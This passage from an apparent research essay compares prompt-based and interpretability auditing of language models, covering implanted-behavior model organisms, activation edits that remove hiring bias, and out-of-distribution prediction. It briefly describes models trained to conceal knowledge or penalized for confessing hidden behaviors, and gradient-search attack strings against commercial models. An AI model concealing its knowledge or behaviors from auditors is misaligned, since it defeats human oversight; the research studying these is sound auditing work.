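This helps explain why the same kinds of tools did well in auditing games and failed in CHIVE. In a model with an implanted behavior, an auditor can look for a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as cakes when the request is for a joke. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behavior is usually something in the prompt, like the default channel name. The model also represents everything else in the prompt, so finding that it represents the channel name doesn't single that out as the cause.

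How well internal tools work also depends on how a behavior was implanted, even when the behavior is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to prefer Italian food, mention submarines in military contexts or treat false facts about baking as true. They adjusted seven training methods to produce similar behavior rates, but the success of internal tools still varied widely. Models that learned the behavior as part of a more realistic training process were often harder to read than those that learned it in a separate step afterward. Models that learned it by imitating another model's responses were usually much harder still.

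Narrow training can also damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that results from damaged models may not generalize.

Tests on implanted behaviors can also make black-box methods look better than they are. The automated text-completion tool in AuditBench succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and then penalized for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that develops an unwanted behavior during ordinary training.

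### A bias that returned with realistic prompts

Access to internals clearly helped in a study of hiring bias, a behavior that nobody had implanted. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates whose resumes differed only in signs of race or gender. Earlier studies had found that telling a model to avoid discrimination nearly eliminated bias, and simple prompts had the same effect in this study.

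The bias came back when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt still told the models not to discriminate. The details also interacted. When the prompt included Meta's description and asked for a yes-or-no answer, three leading commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

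For open models, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the activations instead of the prompt:

1. Run the model on simple invented cases that differ in race, and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a real resume, move each activation v to that midpoint:

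v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the two groups average 1 and 3, then b is 2, and the edit moves every candidate's activations to 2 along that direction and changes nothing else about them. The researchers did the same for gender and applied the edits at every layer.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting they tested, and usually to less than 1. It worked on real resumes and company descriptions, even though the directions came from short invented cases. It also lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

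The edit also helped clarify an experiment that was hard to interpret from prompts alone. Models favored candidates who belonged to an alumni group at the historically Black colleges Howard or Morehouse over those at Georgetown or Emory. But changing the college can also change what a resume suggests about prestige or location. Neutralizing the race direction, which the researchers had found without using any colleges, removed most of the gap. This suggests that the models were inferring race, although the direction could also carry other information correlated with race.

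Both kinds of access were necessary here. Prompts revealed the bias, an edit to the activations reduced it, and more prompts showed that the edit had worked. The commercial models showed the same bias, but outsiders couldn't apply the edit to them.

### What each kind of access supplies

**Candidate causes** are the easiest to get without internals. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. The researchers described each behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behavior. The researchers knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have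 helped the models, and they tested only four cases. Internals are more useful when nobody has noticed a behavior to describe, as with the skepticism about AI regulation. They can also reveal something the model refuses to say. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to conceal that it knew the user was female, and found strong signs of that knowledge in its activations while it was refusing to answer.

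**Tests of causes** depend on where the suspected cause is. Editing the prompt directly tests a cause in the prompt, while intervening on activations can test a state inside the model more directly than any prompt can. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked two small open models to judge moral dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but that model acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses.

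To find out how the suggestion affected the model's response, they compared the probability of each token in a finished response with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Keeping the response fixed removed the random variation between responses. They then searched for the activations that produced the difference and tested them by patching. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through activations at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Prompt edits alone could not have shown this, but the method still needed one to define the effect it traced.

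Casper and colleagues mainly hoped that access to internals would help researchers **draw conclusions about untested inputs**. The best evidence that it can comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly when a task's format changed. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The researchers first found which part of the activations held the result of comparing the price with a limit. They then gave the model a price in an unfamiliar format and copied that part of its activations into runs on familiar questions. If this changed the answers in the way a correct comparison would, the model had probably compared the unfamiliar price correctly.

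With an unfamiliar currency format, this method scored 0.86 on the same scale as the CHIVE table, compared with 0.63 for the model's own output probabilities. It gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 such tests. So a signal found on familiar inputs can remain useful on unfamiliar ones, which could help a company flag doubtful answers during use. But the researchers had to know roughly how the model solved the task. They also had to run the model on each new input before judging it, so the method can't identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble.

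Searches that use a model's gradients can find some inputs that people would miss. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches that used the internals of open models. Some of these searches produce strings that look like nonsense, which a person writing prompts would be very unlikely to try.

None of these results yet shows that we can use a large language model's internals to predict its behavior across a broad range of inputs before running them. A convincing demonstration would use internals to predict where a behavior appears and where it stops, and would do so better than a predictor given only past conversations. CHIVE already provides a small version of that test, and a tool that could trace causes through the weights would be a good candidate to test next.
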